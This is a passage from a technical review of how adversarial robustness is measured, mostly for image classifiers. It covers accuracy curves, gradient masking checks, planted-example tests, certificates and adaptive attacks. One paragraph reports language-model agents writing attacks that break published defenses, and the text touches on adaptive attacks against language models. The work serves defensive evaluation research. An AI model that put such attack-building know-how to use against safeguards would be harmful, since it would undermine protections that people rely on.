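| Attack | Median ℓ2 distance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | infinite | Saralajew and colleagues |
| Many gradient steps | 4.9 | Saralajew and colleagues |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3.24 | Brendel and colleagues (2019) |
| DDN | 1.59 | Brendel and colleagues (2019) |
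| Boundary Attack | 1.4 | Schott and colleagues |
| Brendel & Bethge | 1.15 | Brendel and colleagues (2019) |

At a budget of 2, the model would keep at least 50% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack and at most 50% under the Brendel & Bethge attack. The model was trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, and under ℓ2 it is hardly more robust than the undefended network that Schott and colleagues tested, which had a median distortion of 1.1. The one-step attack, however, makes the model look infinitely better than that network.

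Attacks on the same image can find very different distances because they end in different classes. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) shows a picture of a ship that most attacks caused to be classified as an "airplane", while the paper's own attack caused it to be classified as a "dog" with a much smaller change.

Even the best attack in one paper may be far from the best known result. Brendel and colleagues (2019) report a median ℓ0 distance of 0.07143 for their attack on the same MNIST model. This appears to be a fraction of the 784 pixels, or 56 pixels. Schott and colleagues had already found a median of 4 pixels with a simple attack that adds noise and then restores pixels one at a time.

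A median distance can also show that an accuracy claim is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defense that compresses each image with a Fourier-type transform before classifying it. Its creators claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the gradient calculation, ran Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack, and reported a median distance of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

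A median of whole pixel counts must be a whole number or end in .5, so 14.8 cannot be one and may be a mean. The claim fails either way. If half the images break within 14.8 pixels, accuracy at 55 pixels is at most 50%. If 14.8 is the mean over all images, the limit from the area puts accuracy at 55 pixels at no more than 14.8/55, or 27%.

The comparison with an undefended model is weaker. Carlini and Wagner's published MNIST results give a mean of 16 pixels for a randomly chosen target class and 8.5 for the easiest one, but no median of 15. The attack on the defense was untargeted, so 8.5 is the closer comparison. Tramèr and colleagues say that targeting each class in turn would have found smaller changes but taken ten times as long. The defense may therefore have no benefit, but these two numbers do not establish that.

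### Computation beside distance

The distance also depends on how long the attack ran. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that attacks such as the Boundary Attack have a success rate close to 100% from the beginning, and that further queries only reduce the distance. These attacks can therefore be compared only by distance and number of queries.

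A query-distortion curve plots the median distance against the number of queries. If the curve is still falling at the end, the reported distance is too large. In Brendel and colleagues' 2019 tests under ℓ2, their attack came close to its final distance after about 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's often needed several hundred.

Those curves don't count the queries used for tuning, because each point uses the settings that worked best for that number of queries. Brendel and colleagues tried 96 settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack with five repetitions each, or 480 runs per image. With a single setting and a single run, their own attack's results were 15% to 19% worse. An evaluator who keeps the smallest distance from many runs should therefore report the queries for all of them.

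An attack can also use fewer queries but take longer to run. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, *AttackBench* gives APGD an optimality score of 98% and PDPGD 97.3%. APGD made fewer forward passes, 693 against 999, but took more than three times as long, partly because of how its original code was written. Query counts are easier to compare between computers, but they don't show how long the test took.

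## Comparing models whose curves cross

If one model's curve lies above another's at every budget, its accuracy at any budget and its mean and median distances over all images are at least as high as the other's, so an evaluator can rank the two models by any of these numbers. When the curves cross, the ranking can depend on which number the evaluator uses.

The ten example distances are for a model we will call A. Suppose model B has minimum distances of 0, 0, 4, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 on the same ten images, again in units of 1/255.

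| Budget ε (in 1/255) | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% |
| 8 | 50% | 70% |
| 12 | 30% | 20% |
| 16 | 20% | 0% |

B leads A by 20 points at the standard budget of 8 and trails it by 20 points at 16. Most of B's distances lie just beyond 8, as they might if it had been trained at that budget. B has the higher median distance (10 against 7.5), but A has the higher mean (10.2 against 8.3).

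Testing a few more budgets may not show which model is more robust. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two lists of budgets with none in common, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one classifier leads at every budget on the first list and the other leads at every budget on the second. An evaluator can still compare models at some untested budgets, because robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows. If one model has 60% accuracy at 8/255 and another has 55% at 4/255, the first leads at every budget from 4/255 to 8/255.

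### Crossings in published tests

The most familiar crossing is between an ordinary model and a robust one. In RobustBench's model tables (Croce et al.), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, while the top robust model has 93.68% and 73.71%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared RobustBench's ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones averaged 7.6 points lower in clean accuracy. Someone who expects no attacks might reasonably choose the ordinary model.

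Robust models' curves also cross each other within the range of budgets that researchers normally use. Risse and colleagues attacked four small CIFAR-10 networks, each trained for robustness by a different method:

| Training method | Accuracy at 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training with a wide-margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
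| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide-margin penalty for several distances | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. Readers who saw results for only one of these budgets could reach opposite conclusions, depending on which one was reported.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and larger comparison, covered 15 attacks and 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. One CIFAR-10 model used ordinary adversarial training, and another used TRADES, a variant that gives up some clean accuracy for robustness. Without an attack, the ordinary model was more accurate, 87.3% to 84.9%. Under an iterative attack, the TRADES model was more accurate at 8/255, 56.8% to 48.3%, and still more accurate at 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). This last reversal has little practical importance, because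 images altered that much often look like another class.

Changing the attack also changed how the models ranked. Under a one-step attack at 8/255, adversarial training and Ensemble Diversity, the defense that Tramèr and colleagues later broke, both had 56.0% accuracy. Under the iterative attack, they had 48.3% and 12.2%. Keeping the most successful attack's result for each image fixes this kind of reversal, but it can't remove a crossing between two ideal curves, because each model really is more robust over part of the range.

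Dong and colleagues conclude that researchers should report whole curves. Croce and colleagues object that the Dong study left out some of the best defenses and attacks of its time, and that it sometimes measured higher robustness than the original papers reported. Some of its rankings may therefore reflect weak attacks.

In a newer study with stronger attacks, Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 30 models at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five ranks between budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two ranks.

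Some of these changes in rank mean little. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models lie within 1.6 percentage points of each other, or 16 of the 1,000 test images, so a small change in accuracy can move a model several places. Other changes are too large to dismiss. The model labelled C19 has 70.3% accuracy at 0.5 and C9 has 58.9%, yet C9 leads at larger budgets and has a slightly larger area under its curve.

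Scionis and colleagues present one ImageNet pair as the only ℓ∞ crossing they observed beyond the standard budget, but their tables suggest others. Model I3 has the highest accuracy at 4/255, 54.1%, yet three other models have larger areas under their curves. Each of the three must overtake I3 at some budget, most likely a larger one. On CIFAR-10, model C6 ranks third in accuracy at 8/255 but has the largest area under its curve.

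### The defense frontier and the Defense Optimality Index

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare each curve with a defense frontier. While the attack frontier keeps the smallest distance found for each image, the defense frontier keeps the largest distance that any model in a pool achieves:

d_def(x) = the maximum of d(x; f) over all models f in the pool,

where d(x; f) is the smallest distance that a fixed set of attacks finds for image x on model f. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then

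DOI(f) = area under f's curve / area under the defense frontier,

with both areas measured from budget 0 to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. Suppose the pool contains only models A and B:

| Image | Distance for A | Distance for B | Defense frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
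| 7 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 8 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| 9 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| 10 | 31 | 14 | 31 |
| Mean | 10.2 | 8.3 | 12.2 |

Since the mean distance equals the area under the curve, A scores 10.2/12.2, or 84%, and B scores 8.3/12.2, or 68%.

The abstract of Scionis and colleagues' paper describes the frontier slightly differently from the formula, as the highest robustness of any model at each budget. In the example, that would give 70% at budget 8, which is B's accuracy. The formula gives 80% because it uses the better model for each image. A single model can therefore score 100% only if it is the best in the pool on every image. The highest score in their final results is 87.7%.

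For a given dataset and distance, the DOI divides every model's area by the same number, so it ranks the models in the same order as their mean distances. The division adds a scale that shows how far a model falls short of the best result in the pool for each image.

Scionis and colleagues calculated the DOI with their 4,000-, 8,000- and 12,000-query sets of attacks. Two datasets and four distances give eight rankings, six of which were identical at all three query counts. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the only change involved two models 0.1 points apart at 4,000 queries. The changes were larger under ℓ0, where C15 fell from third to fourth as its score dropped from 60.3% to 56.8%.

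A model's DOI can rise when attacks are given more queries, even though its own curve can only fall, because the frontier falls too. This is why C9's DOI under ℓ0 rose from 60.8% to 64.6%. The three sets draw on the same pool of gradient-based attacks, so the stable rankings show only that giving these attacks more queries has little effect on the order of the models. A different kind of attack could still change that order.

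### Ranks under different distances

Avoiding the choice of a budget still leaves the choice of a distance. These are the DOI ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models at 12,000 queries:

| Model | Distances used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
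| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C6, C8, C11 and C16 each rank first under the distance used in their training. The robustness of C8 and C11 carries over fairly well to the other distances except ℓ∞, while C16 ranks near the bottom under every distance except ℓ0. Training on three distances helped C9 less than one might expect, since it ranks only 15th under ℓ∞, one of the three.

The ImageNet rankings agree much more closely. Three of the ten models rank in the top four under every distance. However, all ten were trained against ℓ∞ changes, so we can't use these results to judge how models trained for different distances would compare.

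Risse and colleagues show that the curves of two linear classifiers may cross under one distance and not under another. An evaluator who finds no crossing under ℓ∞ therefore still has to check ℓ2 if the claim covers both.

### The case for one budget

RobustBench ranks models only at the standard budget for each dataset and distance. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on every submission. This makes results from different years comparable. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 model had 66.56% accuracy at 8/255, and the best now has 73.71%.

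Individual papers often depart from the standard test in small ways. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's for the same models, which is enough to change a model's place in a close ranking.

Testing at one budget also takes less computation than testing at ten, and that budget can be chosen to suit what the models were built for. RobustBench tests models against the kind of perturbation they were trained to resist. Testing a model at 32/255 when it was trained for 8/255 would measure robustness its creators never claimed, and Croce and colleagues count excessively large perturbations among the faults of an earlier benchmark.

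To keep the comparison reliable, RobustBench accepts only models that generally have nonzero gradients, give deterministic outputs and don't run an optimization procedure for each input. Defenses that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable, and RobustBench accepts results from outside attacks that succeed more often.

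In July 2026 Bunzel counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard: 98 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 20 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024 or earlier. As of August 2025, the leaderboard's code had last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories. Researchers still use the leaderboard as a common reference, but it seems to be gaining few new models.

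Even at a fixed budget, the order of the top models can change. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. In Croce and colleagues' model tables it is second, with 73.10%. Those tables appear to list the best known accuracy, which includes results from attacks other than AutoAttack. If so, a stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by 2.2 points and moved it to second place. On ImageNet, the top two models are only 0.12 points apart, or six of the 5,000 test images.

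Choosing a particular budget is harder to justify than fixing one. Croce and colleagues write that the usual budgets are small enough for the true label to stay the same. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that this reason would support other values equally well, and suggests that researchers settled on the usual ones by experience. A standard budget is therefore a useful convention, but a ranking at that budget supports claims about that budget only.

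### Objections to area scores

An area score replaces the choice of a budget with the choice of a range. For models A and B, three ranges give three different results:

| Range of budgets (in 1/255) | Area for A | Area for B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 7.3 | 8.0 | B |
| 0 to 16 | 8.3 | 8.3 | tie |
| 0 to 31 | 10.2 | 8.3 | A |

*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposed an area score over an interval that the evaluator chooses. The DOI removes that choice by extending the interval until the frontier reaches zero. But budgets that nobody considers a practical threat then count as much as the standard ones, and a few images with very large distances can decide the ranking. A's whole lead over B comes from budgets above 16, which only two of A's images withstand.

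The DOI also depends on the pool of models. Suppose someone adds a model that gets every image wrong except image 2, for which its minimum distance is 42. The mean of the frontier rises from 12.2 to 16.2, so A's score falls from 84% to 63% and B's from 68% to 51%. Their order stays the same because both areas are divided by the same mean, but scores from different pools or for different distances are not comparable.

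Scionis and colleagues limit this problem by publishing a fixed pool for others to use. A new model much more robust than those in the pool could then score above 100%, and its curve might still be above zero where the measurement stops. The maintainers would then have to extend the pool and recalculate every score.

The area under the curve also doesn't show at which budgets a model is strong. A model with 50% accuracy from budget 0 to 20 has the same area as one with 100% accuracy from 0 to 10 and none beyond. The second model is better against an attacker limited to a budget of 8, but useless against one who can reach 12. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and advise choosing between models according to the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

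An evaluator who knows in advance which range of budgets matters should state it before running the attacks, then compare the models on the same images within that range. If the curves cross there, the paper should give the budget at which they cross and the sampling error of the difference between the models on each side. Publishing the smallest adversarial distance found for each image lets readers compare the models at other budgets.

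### Rejecting a candidate early

Comparing full curves can take a lot of computation, but a weak candidate may not need the full test. A measured accuracy curve can only fall as the evaluator adds attacks and keeps the smallest distance for each image. If a candidate's curve from a quick test already lies below an established model's curve from a more thorough one, further attacks on the candidate cannot raise it above that curve.

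Scionis and colleagues show this under ℓ∞ with C6 as the established model and C9 as the candidate. C9's curve after 4,000 queries per image lies entirely below C6's after 12,000. At 8/255, C9's accuracy is 36.0% and C6's is 66.7%. Stopping the attack on C9 after 4,000 queries saves up to 8,000 queries per image, or up to 8 million for the 1,000 test images.

The rule can only reject candidates. If the candidate's curve from the quick attack lies above the established model's curve, the attack may have been too weak, and the evaluator must run a larger set of attacks. If the curves cross, the evaluator can reject the candidate only at the budgets where its curve is lower. The same reasoning applies to the area under the curve. If the candidate's area is already smaller, it will stay smaller under further attacks, though the candidate may still be the better model at some budgets.

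The measured curves don't establish Scionis and colleagues' conclusion that C9 is less robust than C6 at every budget, because C6's curve is also an upper estimate that a better attack could lower. Suppose an established model has a measured accuracy of 50% at budget 8 but a true accuracy of 30%, because its gradients mislead the attacks. A candidate with a measured accuracy of 40% and a true accuracy of 38% would be rejected even though it is more robust.

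The shortcut therefore requires an established model that has already withstood attacks designed for it. A mathematical proof of that model's robustness would remove the doubt altogether. If the proof guarantees 45% accuracy at budget 8 and a quick attack leaves the candidate with 40%, the candidate is less robust at that budget on those images, and no later attack can change that.

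## What passing the checks does not prove

An attack can pass every check on the curve and still make a model look more robust than it is. The attack that finds distances 1.5 times too large on all ten example images does this. Its success rate never falls as the budget grows, and it reaches 100% at 46.5/255. At 128/255, where the grey picture limits accuracy to 10%, the attack leaves no image correctly classified. But at 8/255 it leaves 60% accuracy, while the model's true robust accuracy is 50%.

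A much worse attack would pass too:

| Budget ε (in 1/255) | True accuracy | Distances 1.5 times too large | Distances 5 times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 16 | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With distances five times too large, the model seems to lose no accuracy at 8/255, so the measured accuracy is 40 points too high. The curve still falls steadily, stays within the 10% limit at 128/255 and ends at zero.

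The checks miss an attack that overestimates every distance by the same factor, because they compare its results at one budget with its results at another, or with limits that matter only at very large budgets. The error stretches the curve to the right without creating a dip or a plateau. The checks can prove that something is wrong, but passing them rules out only the faults that would have caused a failure.

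In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and their first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. They expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defenses, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, do not satisfy them all. "Not necessary" means that an evaluator can do good work without running every test. They can skip the unbounded attack, for example, but if they run one and it succeeds only 60% of the time, the attack is broken.

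### Parametric Noise Injection

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, unbounded attacks succeed less than 100% of the time, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and a larger budget does not raise success. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that nevertheless treated the absence of all five as proof that a defense did not depend on masking.

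One of the eight is *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018), by Rakin, He and Fan. Their defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values each time it classifies an image. During adversarial training, the network learns how much noise to add. Under seven steps of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a small network with this defense had 45.9% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for the same network adversarially trained without noise.

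The paper addresses all five signs. A one-step attack left 54.5% accuracy, more than the iterative attack left. Adversarial examples made on another model left about 75%. Accuracy fell as the budget grew and eventually reached 0%. The paper did not run a random search, arguing that this was unnecessary because PGD could break the model at larger budgets. That argument is weak because the sign concerns images on which PGD fails at the same budget. The paper also ran PGD for up to 100 steps, found that accuracy stopped falling at about 40, and took this as further evidence that noisy gradients were not the main reason for the improvement.

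More steps do not solve the problem if each step follows the gradient from a single random draw. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the loss by 1 unit on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 5. The gradient from one draw then has the right sign about 58% of the time. Averaging 25 draws reduces the standard deviation to 1, which gives the right sign about 84% of the time.

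Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient in this way on ImageNet models, using 25 draws per step for a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and 5 for a transformer, DeiT-S. All the accuracies below are under ten steps of PGD with five restarts:

| Model and budget | No noise | Noise, one draw per step | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
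| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

With averaged gradients, all 16 noisy models in the study did worse than the models without noise, although the noise had seemed to add as much as 10 points of robustness. A one-step attack with averaged gradients would not have revealed the problem in seven of them, because their accuracy stayed above that of the noise-free model.

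Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper's CIFAR-10 results instead of repeating the five checks on their own models, so the networks that lost their apparent robustness were not the ones that had passed the checks. But a result in the original paper suggests that the CIFAR-10 networks had the same weakness. When Rakin, He and Fan switched off the noise at test time, accuracy under PGD fell from 45.9% to 31.5%, below the 39.1% of the network that had never used noise.

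Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the list of checks, and warn that the longer list would still not catch every case.

### Planting a known adversarial example

It's hard to tell whether an attack has missed an adversarial example when nobody knows whether one exists. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing new attacks on models built to be insecure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turn the defended model itself into such a model. Their binarization test has four steps for each test image:

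1. Draw many random images within the budget (999 for most defenses) and one at its edge.
2. Run all of them, and the original image, through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the image from the edge in one class and all the others in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, and record whether it finds an image within the budget that changes the model's answer.

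The image from the edge is a known adversarial example, so an attack that finds nothing has failed. Because the test keeps nearly all of the defended network, whatever hindered the attack on the defense will probably hinder it in the test too. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95.

The test would probably catch the attack with inflated distances. The planted image lies at the edge of the budget, and this attack can find an error only if the budget is at least 1.5 times the distance to the nearest error. The attack will therefore fail every time unless there are errors much closer than the planted image.

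A score means little if the test is too easy, so the evaluator also tries random images, using about as many queries as the attack. If random search does nearly as well, passing proves nothing. The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted image, which leaves fewer adversarial examples to find. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for one defense, whose accuracy was 32.3% under PGD, 8.2% under APGD and 0.7% under FAB. As the test became harder, the scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0. They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse.

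They applied the test to 13 published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Stronger attacks have broken all 13, and the test flagged the original evaluations of 11. It also led to two of the breaks. The original attack on a defense by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04 because a programming error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, which meant the attack targeted a different model from the one under test. Fixing the error and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0 and cut the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

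The other newly broken defense rejects suspicious images. For such defenses, the planted image must get past the detector. But an attack that ignores the detector could pass if the detector rarely rejects anything in the two-class setting. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector flags. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

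Two flawed evaluations passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test. The evaluation of EMPIR, which combines networks of different numerical precision, used an attack that pushed each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't reveal this fault because its two-class model makes no mistakes on the original images. The evaluation of Feature Scatter also passed Gomes's unbounded test. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test, random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images for Feature Scatter, and they could not make the test harder.

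A low score doesn't invalidate an attack's successes. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, though they had already cut the defenses' accuracy substantially. Their scores suggest that better attacks could lower that accuracy further.

### Indicators of attack failure

The binarization test shows that an attack is weak but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for the cause in the attack's own record of losses, gradients and intermediate images. They define six indicators, each with a remedy:

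| Indicator | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program returns an error | Use the gradient of a similar, simpler step |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Silent success | The last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Save the best image |
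| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy of the defense but not the defense itself | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a limit on distortion | Change the loss |

Only the last indicator repeats a check on the curve. The other five can reveal a problem from runs at a single budget. For example, Pintor and colleagues found that silent success could occur with the PGD versions in the four most popular attack libraries.

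They tested the indicators on 100 images per model. The indicators raised no warnings for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. For each of the seven original evaluations they re-examined, at least one indicator raised a warning, and the suggested remedies cut the reported accuracy sharply. Accuracy fell from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, again to 0% for Ensemble Diversity, and from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that keeps only the largest values in each layer and so makes the gradient erratic. Two indicators still raised warnings for k-Winners-Take-All after the remedies, so even 9% may be too high.

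Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six newer defenses, five of them from RobustBench. Without a distortion limit, the attack failed on between two and ten of the ten images they tried for each defense, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion is too strong for accuracy at 8/255, where the failures are only a reason to investigate further. They show that APGD worked badly at huge budgets, but it may work well at small ones, and the paper reports no stronger attack that lowered the six accuracies.

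They also caution that an attack can raise no warnings and still be too weak. Like software tests, the indicators detect known kinds of fault but can't rule out others.

### Certified bounds

Only a mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum level of robustness. A certificate proves that no change within a given budget makes the model misclassify a particular image. The share of test images with a certificate is the certified accuracy, and at every budget

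certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Suppose a program proves that three of the ten example images are safe at a budget of 8. The true accuracy is then between 30% and the 60% measured by the attack with inflated distances. The proofs don't show that the attack is weak, but they limit how far the measured accuracy can be from the true accuracy.

If the measured curve falls below the certified one, the attack's results or the certificates contain an error. Comparing individual images is a stricter test. If the attack seems to break one of the three certified images at budget 8, there must be an error, even though the measured accuracy of 50% is well above the certified 30%. If a recheck confirms that the altered image is a valid adversarial example, the certificate is wrong.

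Verification programs sometimes issue wrong certificates. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe a 2023 competition in which the verification program Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of tests on vision transformers. The result was later found to be false because of problems with an external solver. To catch such errors, the researchers trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 planted images by a small margin and to resist attack everywhere else. They kept only planted images that strong attacks failed to find. Any program that certifies one of these cases has made a mistake, and the benchmark exposed bugs in three leading programs, including Marabou. The networks are also direct evidence that a strong attack can miss an adversarial example known to exist.

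Rounding can make it hard to tell whether an attack contradicts a certificate. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits. One program could then correctly prove that a model was safe within the limits while another got credit for an error just outside them. Since 2026, counterexamples must stay exactly within the limits. A counterexample that works only because the judges allow a rounding difference of up to 0.0001 in the model's output still earns points, but it can't refute another program's proof. An evaluator comparing an attack with certificates needs to be equally strict, because a change of 8.001/255 doesn't contradict a certificate for 8/255.

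An estimate of the minimum distance to an error can't replace a proof, because gradient masking can mislead the estimate just as it can mislead an attack. CLEVER, for example, samples gradients near an image to estimate how quickly the model's output can change, then uses that to estimate how far away the nearest error must be. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, imagines placing a rounding step in front of a vulnerable network. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER would rate the network as extremely robust.

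Certificates often lie far below the measured curve. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs are often feasible only for networks designed to make them possible, and that they cover particular images, not every image the model might receive. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that randomized smoothing, a leading method, requires a lot of computation and typically certifies only changes so small that even larger ones can be invisible to people.

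### The case for adaptive attacks

Without a tight certificate, the best evidence for a defense is that serious attempts to break it have failed. Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks with their default settings is not a serious attempt, because researchers tuned those attacks on older defenses. The evaluator should instead ask why a standard attack might fail on this defense, then build one that avoids the problem.

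Pintor and colleagues' results show how much the success of standard attacks depends on the defense. On a defense that adds a class for suspicious images, APGD reduced accuracy to 2% with the cross-entropy loss but only to 20% with DLR. The defense gave nearly equal scores to all classes for unfamiliar images, which made the denominator of DLR extremely small. On k-Winners-Take-All, DLR worked better, reducing accuracy to 28%, compared with 35% for cross-entropy. Pintor and colleagues reduced it to 9% by averaging gradients over 2,000 nearby points.

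Testing a defense with an attack labelled "adaptive" does not prove it is robust either. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all 13 of the defenses they examined. Many papers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the defense papers had. They read each paper and its code, guessed why the original attack might be failing, and usually ended up with ordinary gradient descent on a better loss. They also insist on choosing a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.

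No single strategy worked on all 13 defenses, so their success on one did not guarantee success on the next. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The method therefore takes a lot of effort, and the result depends on the evaluator's skill and willingness to break their own work. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated defenses for every ten that proposed them.

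AI may reduce the work of designing these attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the papers and code for 51 real implementations of defenses and asked them to write successful attacks. The best agent succeeded on 21%. Another broke 75% of a set of simplified defenses written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. Language models have become much better at programming and research since these results from March 2025, so the results are no longer good evidence that such attacks can't be automated. But an agent's failure to break a defense, like a person's, would not rule out a better attack.

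### Evaluations since 2025

Recent papers still treat these checks as proof. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. SPSA was weaker on most of the models, and the paper concludes that their gradients are not masked. But SPSA estimated each gradient from only 16 or 32 samples, so it may have been weaker because it used too few. The check was more useful where models failed it, since it revealed masking in one type of model. *MemLoss* (2025) concludes that its defense is free of masking partly because more steps and restarts barely lowered accuracy, but the same would happen if masked gradients had left the attack stuck. Its AutoAttack tests are better evidence.

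Reported accuracies still undergo large corrections. DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, was originally reported to have 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% by computing the gradient through the entire cleaning process, averaging the gradient over many random draws and taking many steps. Such attacks take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) needed two high-end graphics processors for two days to attack a weakened version of this kind of defense, and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1%.

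In malware detection, a defense called PAD-SMA had kept more than 83% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes. For an image classifier, that result would prove that the attacks had failed, but malware has extra constraints, so here it only suggested that they might have. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) argues that existing attacks were poorly suited to yes-or-no features and introduces one designed for them. Under the new attack, PAD-SMA was only marginally more robust than the next-best defense at large budgets, and PAD-SMA needed far more computation.

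The same mistake has spread to privacy research, where attackers try to reconstruct a model's training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that researchers used fixed attacks with fixed settings to test defenses that alter gradients, so apparent privacy could just mean that the attack had failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) judges the use of adaptive attacks on language models to be worse than it was on image classifiers a decade earlier.

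## Curves for language models, where the budget is attempts or computation

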